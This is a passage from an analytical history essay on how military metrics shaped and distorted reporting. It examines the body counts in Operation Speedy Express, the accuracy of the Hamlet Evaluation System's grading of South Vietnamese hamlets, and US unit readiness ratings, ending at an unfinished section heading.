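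President Johnson was probably not deceived. Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, warned him that the press might seize on the earlier underestimate and revive talk of a credibility gap. Moïse criticizes a 1982 CBS documentary on the dispute, over which Westmoreland sued, for leading viewers to think that Johnson did not know. MACV's headquarters and the White House both wanted the public number to stay low, so those with the power to correct it had no reason to.

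Dropping the militias also made the crossover calculation inconsistent. MACV no longer counted militiamen in enemy strength, but it could still subtract their deaths from that total, because a platoon that found a dead militiaman had no practical way to tell him from a guerrilla and every reason to report him.

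## Operation Speedy Express and the effect of body counts on killing

A platoon that reported a dead farmer as an enemy soldier falsified its report, but the farmer might have died even if no one had been counting bodies. In the Mekong Delta, the rice-growing region south of Saigon, pressure for high body counts may also have changed whom American soldiers killed. The main evidence for this comes from Operation Speedy Express, which the US Army's 9th Infantry Division carried out from December 1968 to May 1969.

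### The division and its commander

Nearly six million people lived in the Delta, and State Department officials had feared that a large American force would kill many of them if it fought there. Late in 1968, as serious peace talks began in Paris, American officials started what they called a "land rush" to bring more of the countryside under Saigon's control. According to *Pacification's Deadly Price*, a report for Newsweek (Buckley, 1972), the division used 8,000 infantrymen, 50 artillery pieces, 50 helicopters and 3,381 air strikes by fighter-bombers, most of them in Kien Hoa province.

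The US Army's *Operational Report* (1969), which division headquarters wrote about the three months to the end of January, lists four aims for the division: destroying communist units, securing population centres, helping the pacification programme and contributing to the health and welfare of civilians. What the division did to raise its body count should be judged against all four.

Major General Julian Ewell commanded the division until April 1969, and Colonel Ira Hunt led one of its brigades before becoming his chief of staff. They sent infantry out on night ambushes, trained large numbers of snipers and put night-vision devices on helicopters. Hunt said in 2009 that these tactics had taken the night away from the enemy. William Taylor, a major who served under them, told Turse for a 2008 Type Investigations article that the body count was "the most important measure of success" and that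 the emphasis came from Ewell personally.

The usual American kill ratio was about 10 enemy dead for each American. Ewell's division reported 76 to 1 in March 1969, and Turse's later book on the war gives 134 to 1 for April. Part of that rise could be genuine, since a helicopter crew firing in the dark at people who have not seen it is in little danger. But killing unarmed farmers and counting them as enemy dead would also raise the ratio, because they cannot shoot back.

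### Who counted as a target

In May 1970 an anonymous soldier, who signed some of his letters "Concerned Sergeant", wrote to Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff. He said that his unit's policy was to shoot anyone who ran. Running was supposed to show that a man was an enemy, but helicopters would hover over men in fields until they became frightened and ran, and then the crews shot them.

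Taylor described a similar incident from a flight over rice paddies with Hunt. The door gunner opened fire, and Hunt told him they had just killed two Viet Cong. Taylor had seen no weapons and nobody had fired at them, so he asked how Hunt could tell. Hunt said the two were wearing black pajamas. Taylor replied that he thought farm workers wore those too, and Hunt said, "No, not around here."

According to the sergeant, a map overlay marked populated areas where artillery was not supposed to fire. When the observer who directed the guns told the company commander that a village was off limits, the battalion commander would get angry and "declare a contact", meaning that he reported a fight with the enemy, so that the observer could fire. The sergeant says he was there and there was no fight. By his account, the false report removed the villagers' protection, and anyone who checked the paperwork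 afterwards would have concluded that the unit had followed the rule.

The Army tentatively identified the sergeant as George Lewis, who had served in the division throughout the operation, but there is no record that its investigators contacted him. He died in 2004, before Turse could find him. Several of the officers who support his account had personal reasons to blame Ewell. Robert Gard and Edwin Deagle had feuded with him. David Hackworth, who took over a battalion in January 1969, wrote that many innocent civilians died "because of the Ewell-Hunt drive to have the highest count in the land". But Type Investigations identifies Hackworth as the battalion commander in the sergeant's letters, which would have given him a motive to blame his superiors.

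Hunt denied the allegations in 2006, saying that the division did not fire artillery near villages and that he found it "unbelievable" that soldiers would shoot civilians to raise a body count. Gard is the better witness on the artillery because he commanded it. He said that nobody ever told him of any restriction on firing in or near villages, and that he once argued with Ewell over whether to shell a village after taking mortar fire from it.

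Some civilians died for reasons unconnected to the body count, such as a frightened officer's mistake. Deagle, by then second-in-command of a battalion, listened on the radio as an ambush killed one of its company commanders. The lieutenant who took over gave a helicopter imprecise instructions, and its rockets killed about 145 civilians in a town.

### What 748 weapons can show

The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead (10,889 in some accounts). MACV's summary gives 242 American dead and other accounts give 267, so the claim implies a kill ratio of between 41 and 45 to 1 for the whole operation. Gard said that 45 to 1 "simply defies my imagination".

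The division's own intelligence makes the claimed total of 10,899 dead look odd. Its report for the first months of the operation describes the enemy as widely dispersed and trying to avoid contact, and most of the battalions it lists in the main provinces had 100 to 300 men. The total equals about 36 entire battalions of 300 men. Village guerrillas and replacements would account for some of the dead, but a great many of them would have to have been killed for the total to be right.

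The number of captured weapons first aroused suspicion, because there were only 748, or one for every 14.6 reported dead. Alex Shimkin, a Newsweek reporter who spoke Vietnamese, noticed the disparity in 1971 while reading MACV's documents. Captured weapons are a useful check on body counts because units have to hand them in, which makes them harder to invent than deaths reported over the radio.

The ratio does not give the number of civilians, however. If units reported only real bodies and every enemy fighter was armed, then:

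dead fighters per captured weapon = (reported dead − civilians) ÷ captured weapons

| Assumed civilians among the 10,899 | Fighters killed | Dead fighters per weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,899 | 14.6 |
| 3,270 (30 per cent) | 7,629 | 10.2 |
| 5,000 | 5,899 | 7.9 |
| 7,000 | 3,899 | 5.2 |

Even if 5,000 of the dead were civilians, the division recovered only about one in eight of the weapons that dead fighters had carried. To estimate civilian deaths from the 748 recovered weapons, an investigator would have to know how many weapons American units normally recovered in this terrain. The ratio of weapons to bodies also cannot separate dead civilians from invented bodies, because neither adds to the number of weapons recovered.

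MACV's monthly summaries offer limited evidence, but they show that infantry in the Delta could find weapons when they had a battlefield to search. On 24 February a unit sweeping an area found eight enemy soldiers who had died the day before, along with seven weapons. On 22 May infantry fought for more than 13 hours, then found 101 bodies and 21 weapons. Eight entries from March and May that list captured weapons total 347 dead and 87 weapons, or about four dead per weapon. That ratio is favourable because it leaves out every fight that produced no weapons. The entries for helicopter attacks on the nights of 28 and 30 March list 65 claimed deaths and no weapons.

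### The Army's explanation

MACV replied to Newsweek in December 1971. It accepted the ratio but said it could not substantiate the claim that a considerable proportion of the dead were civilians. According to MACV, helicopters had killed many of the enemy, often at night, so soldiers could seldom recover the dead fighters' weapons. MACV also said that fighters could drop their weapons into canals and paddies, that too many Americans would have died searching heavily booby-trapped areas, and that many guerrillas had no firearm.

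The night helicopters must account for some of the missing weapons. But crews that could not land to collect weapons also could not check whether the dead had been armed. If most of the killing took place this way, as Newsweek's research indicated, the division could not have known how many of the 10,899 people it reported killing were soldiers.

The claim that weapons were lost in canals is less convincing. The sergeant wrote that when men had claimed a weapon but had none to hand in, they said that bullets had destroyed it or that it had fallen into a canal or paddy. He pointed out that in the dry season many of the canals and all the paddies were dry. Speedy Express took place largely in the dry season, and the division was following plans that included a "Dry Weather Campaign Plan" dated November 1968.

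Hunt repeated the terrain argument in a later history of the division. In *Mortal Sins of Omission*, a hostile review in Truthdig, Turse replied that South Vietnamese forces in the Delta had captured more than 11 times as many weapons over the same period, which would be over 8,000. The terrain therefore did not make weapons impossible to find. But the South Vietnamese probably had far more men there, and Turse does not say how many enemy dead they claimed, so the comparison does not show that they found more weapons per body.

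Deagle made a closer comparison, between the division's ten infantry battalions, which all served under the same general. He analysed the division's statistics and found that one battalion had captured 40 per cent of the weapons, about six times the average of the other nine. However, that battalion was his own, and the division's report places its base in Long An province, where it may have faced a better-armed enemy than the battalions in Kien Hoa.

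Buckley called the explanation about unarmed guerrillas "patently false" and wrote that virtually all the Viet Cong were well armed, but his article doesn't give the evidence. MACV's claim is plausible for part-time village militiamen, but MACV had removed them from its estimate of enemy strength in 1967, partly because it judged that they contributed little to the war. If the unarmed dead of 1969 were these militiamen, the division was winning praise for killing people MACV no longer counted as enemy forces.

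### How many civilians died

Nobody counted the civilian dead, so every estimate is rough. Buckley's article cites an American official with long experience in the Delta, who estimated that if 10,899 people had died, at least 5,000 were noncombatants. Elsewhere the article gives the figure as "perhaps as many as 5,000", which makes it a maximum instead of a minimum. John Paul Vann, who ran the American pacification effort in the Delta from February 1969, reportedly put noncombatants at 30 per cent or more of those killed there, which would be about 3,300 or more of the division's total.

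In December 1969 the National Liberation Front, the political organization of the Viet Cong, accused the division of slaughtering 3,000 people, mostly old people, women and children, between 1 December 1968 and 1 April 1969. The Front had reason to exaggerate, but its figure is lower than the American official's. It covers only four of the operation's six months, and at the same rate the whole operation would have killed about 4,500 people. The Front may also have counted some villagers as its own fighters whom an American official would have called civilians.

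Buckley's hospital records are better evidence than any of these estimates, because the staff gained nothing from the body count. The civilian hospital in Ben Tre, the capital of Kien Hoa, treated 1,882 civilians with war wounds during the operation. Viet Cong fire had wounded 451 of them and friendly fire the other 1,431, or 76 per cent. Civilian injuries rose in March, when the division claimed to have killed more than 3,000 enemy, a record for any American division. That month the hospital treated 25 people wounded by the Viet Cong and 343 wounded by friendly fire, compared with an average of about 218 wounded by friendly fire in the other five months.

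Buckley took "friendly" to mean American, although the category could have included South Vietnamese guns. The records also cannot show what the gunners intended, but they do rule out the possibility that officers simply invented the highest body count, because somebody was hitting many more people that month.

In 1972 the Army's inspector general wrote that the precise number of civilian casualties could not be determined, but that "a fairly solid case can be constructed" for several thousand, "between 5,000 and 7,000". HeraldNet's obituary of Ewell, *Controversial Vietnam general urged body counts* (2009), quotes the passage. In military usage, "casualties" usually means the wounded as well as the dead, but Turse reads the figure as a death toll when he says it makes Newsweek's estimate look low.

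The Ben Tre records give his reading some support. The hospital served one small area, and many of the wounded died on the way or went elsewhere. If the figure of 5,000 to 7,000 included everyone American fire killed or injured, this one hospital treated between a fifth and more than a quarter of them. That is possible but seems high. The inspector general probably either meant deaths or gave too low a total.

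The sergeant estimated that his brigade claimed 1,200 to 1,500 kills a month. He assumed that only a tenth were murders, which made 120 to 150 a month, and called this a My Lai each month. He thought the real share was much higher. American troops killed about 500 people in the My Lai massacre of 1968, more than three times his monthly figure. But if the inspector general's 5,000 to 7,000 were all deaths, they would come to about 830 to 1,170 a month for the whole division, and the comparison to My Lai would understate the killing.

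### Whether the count caused the killing

Heavy civilian losses would not by themselves show that the body count caused them. Firing this much artillery in densely settled country will kill many civilians, as the State Department had predicted, whatever headquarters measures. Even Guenter Lewy, whom Turse accuses of minimizing American atrocities, accepted that the free use of firepower in the Delta "undoubtedly caused havoc". A general might have used that much firepower simply to win quickly and save his own men.

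The division's headquarters blamed the enemy, reporting that Viet Cong fighters in Kien Hoa could escape only by mixing with local people, who had become "the innocent victims" of the fighting. This fairly describes one cause of the civilian deaths. The report also shows that by February 1969, the month before they claimed the record, the division's leaders knew that civilians were dying.

Ewell and Hunt defended themselves in *Sharpening the Combat Edge* (1974), which they wrote at the Army's invitation. They denied being obsessed with the body count and maintained that doing maximum damage to the enemy had ended up "unbrutalizing" the war. Subordinates said that Ewell never ordered them to kill civilians. The sergeant wrote that he knew of no such order either, but that the results were the same as if there had been one.

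Commanders can encourage indiscriminate killing without ordering it if they reward high body counts and do not ask who the dead were. In 1970 the Army's acting general counsel asked a respected Vietnam veteran to review the sergeant's letter. The reviewer thought the pressure for a high count would be practically irresistible, especially where rest periods and decorations depended on it. He expected it to make soldiers kill without discrimination, "or at least" report every Vietnamese they hit as an enemy, which would falsify the count without changing whom they killed. He was reasoning from the incentives and had not investigated the division, so his opinion does not show which of these its units did.

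Accounts of how soldiers chose their targets are more direct evidence. Hovering over a farmer until he runs, then shooting him, raises the body count but does nothing for pacification. Gary Nordstrom, a medic, said that his unit fired on Vietnamese several times only because they were running, and that at least once he confirmed that they were dead. Vann's deputy recalled that Vann had flown on the night missions and found crews shooting at any people, houses or water buffalo they could see, without trying to identify civilians. This account is second-hand, from notes of a 1975 interview, but Vann also told a colleague in 1971 that advisers had documented "literally hundreds of horrible examples" from airborne hunting missions across the Delta.

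The evidence makes it likely that the demand for bodies led some units to kill people they would otherwise have left alone, but it doesn't show what share of the civilian dead were killed for this reason. A proper investigation in 1971 might have, but Westmoreland's office dropped the inquiry that September, after a legal adviser said the Army could legitimately discount anonymous letters. The Army could investigate when it chose to, and its files on other cases contain 320 incidents that investigators substantiated, according to Turse in *Civilian Killings Went Unpunished*. So the lack of any court-martial over civilian deaths in Speedy Express is not evidence that the division did nothing wrong.

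The division's superiors could have made the same check as Shimkin from the start, because MACV's own summary gave both the enemy dead and the captured weapons. Hackworth wrote that when Hunt recommended a citation based on the kill ratio, Hunt left out that the division had the lowest ratio of captured weapons to enemy dead in Vietnam. Abrams called the division's performance "magnificent" when he promoted Ewell in April 1969.

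Officials could also claim success by measuring control. According to Buckley, Viet Cong control of Kien Hoa fell from 45 to 24 per cent, and officials said they had pacified some 120,000 people. A village elder told him that 5,000 people had lived in his village before 1969 and none in 1970. Villagers who fled to refugee centres moved from areas the Viet Cong had held to areas the government held, so the government's share of the population could rise without anyone changing sides.

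## The Hamlet Evaluation System: computerized scores for control of the countryside

By 1969 the Americans had an official system for producing percentages like the ones for Kien Hoa. From January 1967 the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) put nearly every known hamlet in South Vietnam into one of six categories each month. McNamara had asked for it to track pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under Saigon's control, because the earlier joint American and South Vietnamese reports had shortcomings.

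### How a hamlet got its grade

About 220 districts had an American adviser, an officer who worked alongside the South Vietnamese district chief. The advisers covered almost 12,000 hamlets, an average of more than 50 each, and every month they filled in a worksheet on each one.

The worksheet had 18 indicators. Nine concerned security, such as Viet Cong attacks and the hamlet's defence plan, and nine concerned development, such as medical care and public works. Each indicator had descriptions of five conditions, from E (worst) to A (best), and the adviser chose the closest. For education, a hamlet with no government schooling got an E, and one with only part-time teaching got a D. It got a C if it had proper primary classes but at least 25 per cent of its children were not enrolled, and a B if at least 90 per cent were enrolled. An A required at least 90 per cent to attend, along with literacy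 classes for adults and access to further schooling. A hamlet with 80 per cent of its children enrolled matched neither the C nor the B description.

American staff at the province reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon, where MACV fed them into a computer. According to *Hamlet Evaluation System Files*, the US National Archives' documentation for the surviving data, the computer counted an E as 1 and an A as 5, added up the 18 marks, and turned the total into a grade.

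| Total of the 18 marks | Grade |
|---|---|
| 81–90 | A |
| 63–80 | B |
| 45–62 | C |
| 27–44 | D |
| 18–26 | E |

A hamlet under Viet Cong control got the label VC instead of a score. MACV sent the results to Pentagon analysts, who wrote reports for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the secretary of defense and the president.

The bands amount to averaging the 18 marks and rounding to the nearest letter, so an adviser who raised one indicator from D to C would move a hamlet with 44 points into the C band. That mattered because analysts treated A, B and C as roughly equivalent to "secure" in the older reports, and D and E as "contested". Higher development marks could also offset poor security marks. A hamlet with a D on all nine security indicators and a C on all nine development indicators would score 18 + 27 = 45 and count as secure.

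### What the Simulmatics team tested

By June 1967 MACV thought the system was ready for a field test, and the Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation to run it. Starting in August 1967, the company's teams visited 18 provinces and 40 districts and questioned the advisers, promising them anonymity (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968, *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*). In 28 of the districts, students from Saigon University separately interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The students and the Americans stayed apart in the field so that residents would not connect them.

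The analysts made their own grades of the hamlets from the interviews, then compared them with the advisers'. Pool and colleagues cautioned that this tested reliability but not validity, because nobody had a true measure of pacification to compare the grades with. If an adviser and a hamlet chief both misjudged the Viet Cong's strength in the same way, the test would count that as agreement.

They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

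| Advisers' grades compared with those from | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The team's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Villagers | 0.07 | not available | not available |

Pool and colleagues called the security ratings highly reliable, which is generous for a correlation of 0.53. They reasonably argued that the figure understated the advisers' accuracy, since the interview ratings also contained considerable error. Agreement with villagers was hardly better than chance. The two sets of grades came within one letter of each other in 68.9 per cent of hamlets, compared with 66.8 per cent expected by chance.

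The teams could not safely visit any hamlet in category E or VC. This probably lowered the correlations, because raters agree more easily when the cases range from very good to very bad. It also means that the study cannot show whether advisers were right about the most dangerous hamlets. The study concluded that the system was "basically sound" nationally and down to the district level, but not yet good enough for planning hamlet by hamlet.

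### Seven too high and one too low

Pool and colleagues also concluded that advisers were not inflating their ratings, but their own comparison casts doubt on this. Of the 28 advisers whose districts they could check, 20 agreed with the analysts, seven rated their districts higher and one rated his lower. If errors were equally likely in both directions, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 7 per cent of the time.

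The 20 advisers who agreed are weaker evidence than they look, because "agreed" meant only that the district's average was within one letter grade. An adviser who gave a B to every hamlet that the analysts thought deserved a C would have counted as agreeing. The results by hamlet are even more one-sided, with 31 rated too high, two too low and 73 in agreement. Pool and colleagues describe these figures once as a comparison with villagers and once as a comparison with their analysts. One of the labels is probably wrong, but the imbalance is large whichever is right.

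They acknowledged that advisers were more optimistic than other sources overall, and substantially so about development, though not about security. But they denied that advisers were raising grades to impress their superiors, relying mostly on what people told them. All the provincial officials they interviewed denied using changes in the grades to judge advisers, and only one of the 40 advisers said he considered how his superior would receive his ratings. Two said that a district chief had pressed them over particular hamlets, without success. Anonymity makes these answers more credible, but an officer might still be reluctant to admit to dishonest reporting.

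The advisers' high ratings are at least as consistent with ignorance as with ambition. None of the ten advisers with fewer than 40 hamlets to grade gave high ratings, compared with four of the 13 who had 40 to 79 and three of the five who had 80 or more. Of the seven who gave high ratings, six had no training in Vietnamese, and all worked in districts without an American civilian adviser.

Advisers' ignorance could inflate ratings because three-quarters of them relied on the district chief for information, and he had reasons to want his district to look secure. An adviser who couldn't speak the language or visit most of his hamlets could pass on the chief's exaggerations in good faith.

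Time in the post is harder to interpret. One of the 11 advisers in their first three months rated high, compared with six of the 17 who had been there longer. With so few cases, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Pool and colleagues suggested that the optimists might simply know more, and noted that they tended to use more kinds of sources. They also wrote that the optimists spent more time on their reports, but their figures show the opposite, with five of the 14 advisers who took less than ten hours a month rating high and only one of the eight who took 20 hours or more. Another possible explanation is that advisers came to see their districts' grades as their own record the longer they stayed.

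A second test looked at how advisers changed their grades from month to month, and it was no more conclusive. Upward changes outnumbered downward ones by roughly five to one in the provincial averages. Most changes were small, and some of the improvement was probably real, but Pool and colleagues conceded that declines might have gone unreported.

The system's defenders argued that an optimistic starting point does not affect the trend. This holds only if the optimism stays constant. If advisers graded a tenth of all hamlets too high one year and a fifth the next, the share of hamlets rated secure could rise by as much as ten percentage points although nothing in the countryside had changed.

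### Whether the pressure came later

In the autumn of 1967 advisers had little reason to cheat. The researchers scored how much emphasis each district team put on the hamlet report, and the average was 2.78 on a seven-point scale. Only four of the 18 provinces pressed their districts hard about it. Provincial officials knew too little about the districts to judge an adviser by the grades he gave hamlets, and no adviser thought they could.

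Pool and colleagues expected this to change. As the report became more prominent, they warned, superiors who lacked a better way of judging an adviser might start using his grades. They recommended that MACV issue rules to reward candour and accuracy, instead of progress, in officers' efficiency reports, which influenced promotion. They also saw that even an order to take the grades more seriously might sound like a demand for higher ones. Pool and colleagues further proposed letting an adviser put an asterisk beside a grade he had changed because he had learned something, so that analysts would not think the hamlet itself had changed.

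Moïse writes that Vietnamese and American officers pushed ratings up to help their careers, which is what the people Simulmatics interviewed had feared would happen. He is describing the system's whole life, and does not say when the practice began or how many grades it affected. His account and the Simulmatics interviews can therefore both be accurate if there was little pressure in the system's first year and more once Washington was watching the results. This is plausible, but there is no second study that could have tested it, such as a repeat of the 1967 interviews in 1969 or 1970 with the same method.

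HES grades could fall even under pressure. The number of hamlets in categories A to C dropped from 5,331 in January 1968 to 4,679 in May, after the Tet Offensive. Moïse thinks the HES was probably more realistic than either the body count or MACV's figures for enemy strength, and the drop is a good reason to agree with him. MACV's count of North Vietnamese troops was badly wrong at the same time.

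By 1969 policy itself favoured a high count of secure hamlets. Under what officials called "fast-and-thin" pacification, the government tried to establish at least superficial control over as many hamlets as possible before strengthening its hold anywhere. At the beginning of 1970 four-fifths of hamlets were in categories A to C, but fewer than 4 per cent were in A. Even if the grading was accurate, a reader who saw only the first figure would have overestimated how firmly Saigon held the countryside.

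### Hamlets that nobody graded

A percentage also depends on which hamlets go into the total. If the Viet Cong controlled a place completely and it had no government administration, Saigon might not recognize it as a hamlet, and it would be missing from the VC category. The Americans found hundreds of unlisted hamlets after the first report and added them. From 1968 the system also had a category called "Other", which according to Moïse probably meant in most cases that the people responsible had not evaluated the hamlets.

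In January 1969, 6,851 hamlets were in categories A to C. That was 60 per cent of the 11,347 hamlets with a grade or a VC label, or 53 per cent if the total also includes the 1,668 in "Other".

| | Categories A to C | Total from A to VC | "Other" | A to C, without "Other" | A to C, with "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1968 | 5,331 | 11,846 | 916 | 45% | 42% |
| May 1968 | 4,679 | 11,563 | 1,160 | 40% | 37% |
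| January 1969 | 6,851 | 11,347 | 1,668 | 60% | 53% |

The lower figure assumes that none of the ungraded hamlets was secure. If all of them were, the share would be 65 per cent. The lower figure is still the better guess, because an adviser was probably less likely to grade a hamlet he could not safely reach. The choice also affects the trend, since the share of secure hamlets rose by 15 percentage points between January 1968 and January 1969 with "Other" excluded and by 11 with it included.

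The scores looked better as percentages of population than as percentages of hamlets. In the January 1969 figures, about 70 per cent of people lived in hamlets rated A to C. A year later the share was 90 per cent, but part of that increase came from adding people in urban areas to the count, which grew from 10.75 million to nearly 16.7 million.

The population figures were also unreliable because advisers in the Simulmatics study were more likely to overrate large hamlets. They rated 41 per cent of hamlets with more than 2,500 people too high, compared with 21 per cent of those with fewer than 1,000. Each mistake about a large hamlet also counted more people as secure than a mistake about a small one. As in Kien Hoa, the government's share of the population could also grow because bombing and shelling had emptied the areas it did not control.

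### Taking the score away from the adviser

The Simulmatics team found that each adviser had worked out his own way of translating what he saw into letter grades, and 28 of the 40 found this difficult. One indicator depended on how long Viet Cong units outside a hamlet would take to reach it, and advisers were unsure whether to assume the units would travel on foot or by motorized sampan. A few advisers remarked that much of the United States would struggle to earn an A for development. Some gave hamlets an E for medical care because no mobile medical team visited, although a good government clinic was a short ride away.

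In HES 70, the Pentagon's redesigned version of the system, advisers answered factual multiple-choice questions about each hamlet and village instead of grading them. They answered some questions monthly and others quarterly, and could mark a question "unknown". A computer in Saigon then calculated the grade. It first scored 19 aspects of pacification, such as enemy military presence, law enforcement and land tenure. It combined these into six broader scores, then into three for security, politics, and social and economic conditions, and finally into one letter. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, an online index of the system's manuals, lists a program called "Bayesian Score" among those that did the calculations.

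Bayesian scoring starts with experts' estimates of how often each answer would occur in hamlets of each grade, and uses those estimates to work backwards from the answers to the most likely grade. For two possible grades, the rule for each answer is:

new odds of D against B = old odds × (share of D hamlets with this answer ÷ share of B hamlets with this answer)

In a made-up example, a hamlet starts with even odds of being a B or a D. The adviser reports that a Viet Cong squad entered it last month. The experts expect this in 60 per cent of D hamlets and 10 per cent of B hamlets, so the odds become six to one in favour of a D. He also reports that the hamlet chief sleeps at home. They expect this in 30 per cent of D hamlets and 90 per cent of B hamlets, which cuts the odds to two to one, so the hamlet is still probably a D. The real system had more grades and many more questions, but the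 same answers produced the same grade everywhere in the country.

Separating the reporter from the scorer made one kind of gaming much harder. Under the 1967 rules, an adviser could raise a hamlet from D to C by taking a hopeful view of an ambiguous description, and nobody could prove him wrong. To get the same upgrade under the new rules, he had to give a false answer to a factual question, such as whether a squad had entered the hamlet, and an inspector could check it. But the computer could not detect false answers, or correct the reports of an adviser whose only source was the district chief.

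The change also gave new power to whoever set the weights. In January 1971 the Pentagon gave more weight to political factors, such as terrorism and the Viet Cong's underground organization, so a hamlet's grade could change that month even if all its answers stayed the same. Because the system stored the answers, analysts could rescore old reports under new rules. A Defense Department task force, the Vietnam Special Studies Group, wrote its own rule using about ten of the answers, in which certain signs of Viet Cong influence ruled out a rating of government control. Under a rule like that, good schools could no longer make up for bad security, as they could in 1967.

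According to NARA, Vietnamese officials supplied the reports after the American advisers withdrew in 1972, and the data end in January 1974. These officials worked for the government whose control the grades measured.

### What scholars have done with the data

Few wars have left monthly records on thousands of small places, and political scientists have used the Hamlet Evaluation System's records to study questions the Pentagon was not asking. In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (2009), Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher compared violence against civilians with which side controlled each hamlet. They found that the insurgents targeted individuals mainly where they had the upper hand but not full control. American and South Vietnamese forces used indiscriminate violence mainly in the areas the insurgents dominated most, and the most evenly contested places saw less of both kinds of violence.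 In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), Kalyvas, Kocher and Thomas Pepinsky found that bombing shifted control of hamlets towards the Viet Cong.

Inflated grades distort this research less than they distorted claims of progress. If every adviser rated his hamlets a little too high, a comparison between bombed and unbombed hamlets would come out much the same. Bias that varied between districts, as it did in 1967 with advisers' workload and knowledge of Vietnamese, would be more of a problem if the more biased districts also received more or fewer bombs. The grades also partly reflect enemy attacks, so anyone who uses them to explain violence will find some connection simply because violence went into the score. Because the answers to individual questions survive, researchers can remove the questions about attacks and rescore control from the rest.

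## Unit readiness ratings in the US military

American commanders have to grade their own units every month on how ready they are for war, whereas the advisers who filled in hamlet worksheets graded places that South Vietnamese officials governed. A unit's grade, called a C-level (short for category level), runs from C-1 to C-4. A C-1 unit has the people, equipment and training for everything its service created it to do, and a C-4 unit needs more of them before it can do that.

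These grades feed into reports to Congress, crisis planning, decisions about which forces to use, and budgets, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Commanders Readiness Handbook* (2020). Commanders therefore have reasons to report high grades, though a service that wants more money can have reasons to report low ones. There was hardly any such incentive to underreport body counts.

### How a unit gets its grade

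The services follow a common instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2011) and add their own details. The U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2010), which the Army replaced with a new edition in 2022, divides readiness into four measured areas. For personnel, a unit compares the number of soldiers available with the number it needs and checks whether enough of them have the right skills and rank. For equipment on hand, it counts the equipment it has or could get within 72 hours, working or not. For equipment condition, it calculates the share of its equipment that works, and for training, the share of its essential tasks that it can perform to standard.

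Each area gets a level from 1 to 4, and the worst level sets the overall grade, so a battalion with all the soldiers it needs but no working trucks still gets a poor grade. The 1967 hamlet system, by contrast, averaged its marks.

Commanders may not alter the four levels, but they may raise or lower the overall grade if the official definition of another grade fits their unit better. Under the 2010 rules, a battalion commander could change the grade by one step on his own authority and by two with approval from a colonel or higher. A general commanding a division could change it by two. Only Army headquarters could approve a three-step increase, from C-4 to C-1. Anyone who changed a grade had to explain why in writing.

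The same edition introduced a rule that active-duty units back from a deployment would report C-5 for 180 days, and reserve units for 365, while they rebuilt. The rule was reasonable because these units could not be ready and the Army knew why. But it also moved units out of the C-4 category by redefinition, without making them any readier. Any comparison of the number of unready units before and after 2010 has to include the C-5 units.

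### One battalion and four reports

Suppose a transport battalion needs 400 soldiers and 100 trucks. It has 372 soldiers available (93 per cent) and 92 trucks (92 per cent), and 70 of those trucks work (76 per cent). It can perform eight of its ten essential tasks to standard (80 per cent) and needs practice at the other two.

The U.S. Space Force's *Readiness Reporting* (2026) defines level 1 for equipment on hand as 90 per cent or more, level 2 as 80 to 89, level 3 as 65 to 79, and level 4 as anything lower. Bands vary by area and by service, but this example applies the same ones to all four areas for simplicity. The battalion gets a 1 for personnel, a 1 for equipment on hand, a 3 for equipment condition and a 2 for training, so it is rated C-3. The four percentages average 85, which would be enough for C-2.

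Suppose the commander knows that parts for 15 of the 22 broken trucks will arrive tomorrow, so he raises the grade to C-2 and explains why. Once his mechanics fit the parts, 85 trucks will work, training will be the weakest area, and the formula will also give C-2.

Another commander has the same battalion but no parts on the way. He records four broken trucks as working, bringing the total to 74 of 92, or 80 per cent. This raises equipment condition to level 2, so the formula gives him C-2 without any upgrade. A third commander has 85 trucks that start in the morning but doubts they would survive a long drive, so he lowers his calculated C-2 to C-3.

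| Report | Trucks reported working | Equipment condition | Calculated grade | Grade sent up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, unchanged | 70 of 92 | 3 | C-3 | C-3 |
| Accurate, upgraded | 70 of 92 | 3 | C-3 | C-2 |
| Four false entries | 74 of 92 | 2 | C-2 | C-2 |
| Accurate, downgraded | 85 of 92 | 1 | C-2 | C-3 |

An officer who sees only the last column cannot tell the upgraded battalion from the one with false entries. But the upgrade leaves a calculated grade and a written reason that someone can question later. The only way to find the false entries is to visit the battalion and start the trucks. If the Army abolished upgrades, a commander under pressure to report C-2 could still make false entries, which are harder to detect.

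### The case for the commander's judgment

A readiness formula can overstate a unit's condition. The Space Force's rules count people as available even if they have not finished their training. They also count people away on temporary duty, because the unit could recall them. Under a temporary procedure, major equipment that only partly works also counts as available, so a squadron whose radars were all partly broken could score 100 per cent for equipment condition. Its commander would know the radars' real state and could lower the overall grade to reflect it.

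The four areas also measure a unit's resources more than its ability to use them. *Measurement of Combat Effectiveness During Peacetime Preparation for War*, a study by Lieutenant Colonel Maurice Mayfield for the US Army War College, treated the Army's unit status report as a measure of efficiency and looked elsewhere for measures of effectiveness. A commander who has watched his soldiers in exercises knows things about their leadership and cohesion that counts of people and trucks leave out.

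The rules treat upgrades and downgrades alike, but a commander's superiors probably don't. The advisers who rated hamlets in Vietnam also used their judgment, and they rated too high far more often than too low. Readiness ratings may also tend to be too high, and counting the upgrades and downgrades would be a first step in checking.

Congress used to get more of the information needed for such a check. Until December 2024, federal law required the Pentagon's readiness reports to summarize each upgrade or downgrade that a unit's commander issued. The current text of the U.S. Code on govinfo requires only the total number of each by service. Totals would show whether commanders upgrade more often than they downgrade, but not whether the upgraded units deserved their ratings.

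The services have tried to reduce this pressure with rules. An older edition of the Army regulation, excerpted by the standards distributor GlobalSpec, described the report as "not a unit report card" and instructed superiors not to use it to compare commanders. The Space Force now bars superiors from using readiness reports in a commander's performance appraisal, and from changing or delaying a subordinate's report. It also requires a commander to obtain a waiver before changing his overall grade. These rules are sensible, and the ban on using reports in appraisals goes further than anything MACV adopted for the hamlet grades. But it can't make a colonel forget a year of C-3 reports when he writes the appraisal.

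### From the hollow force to a single system

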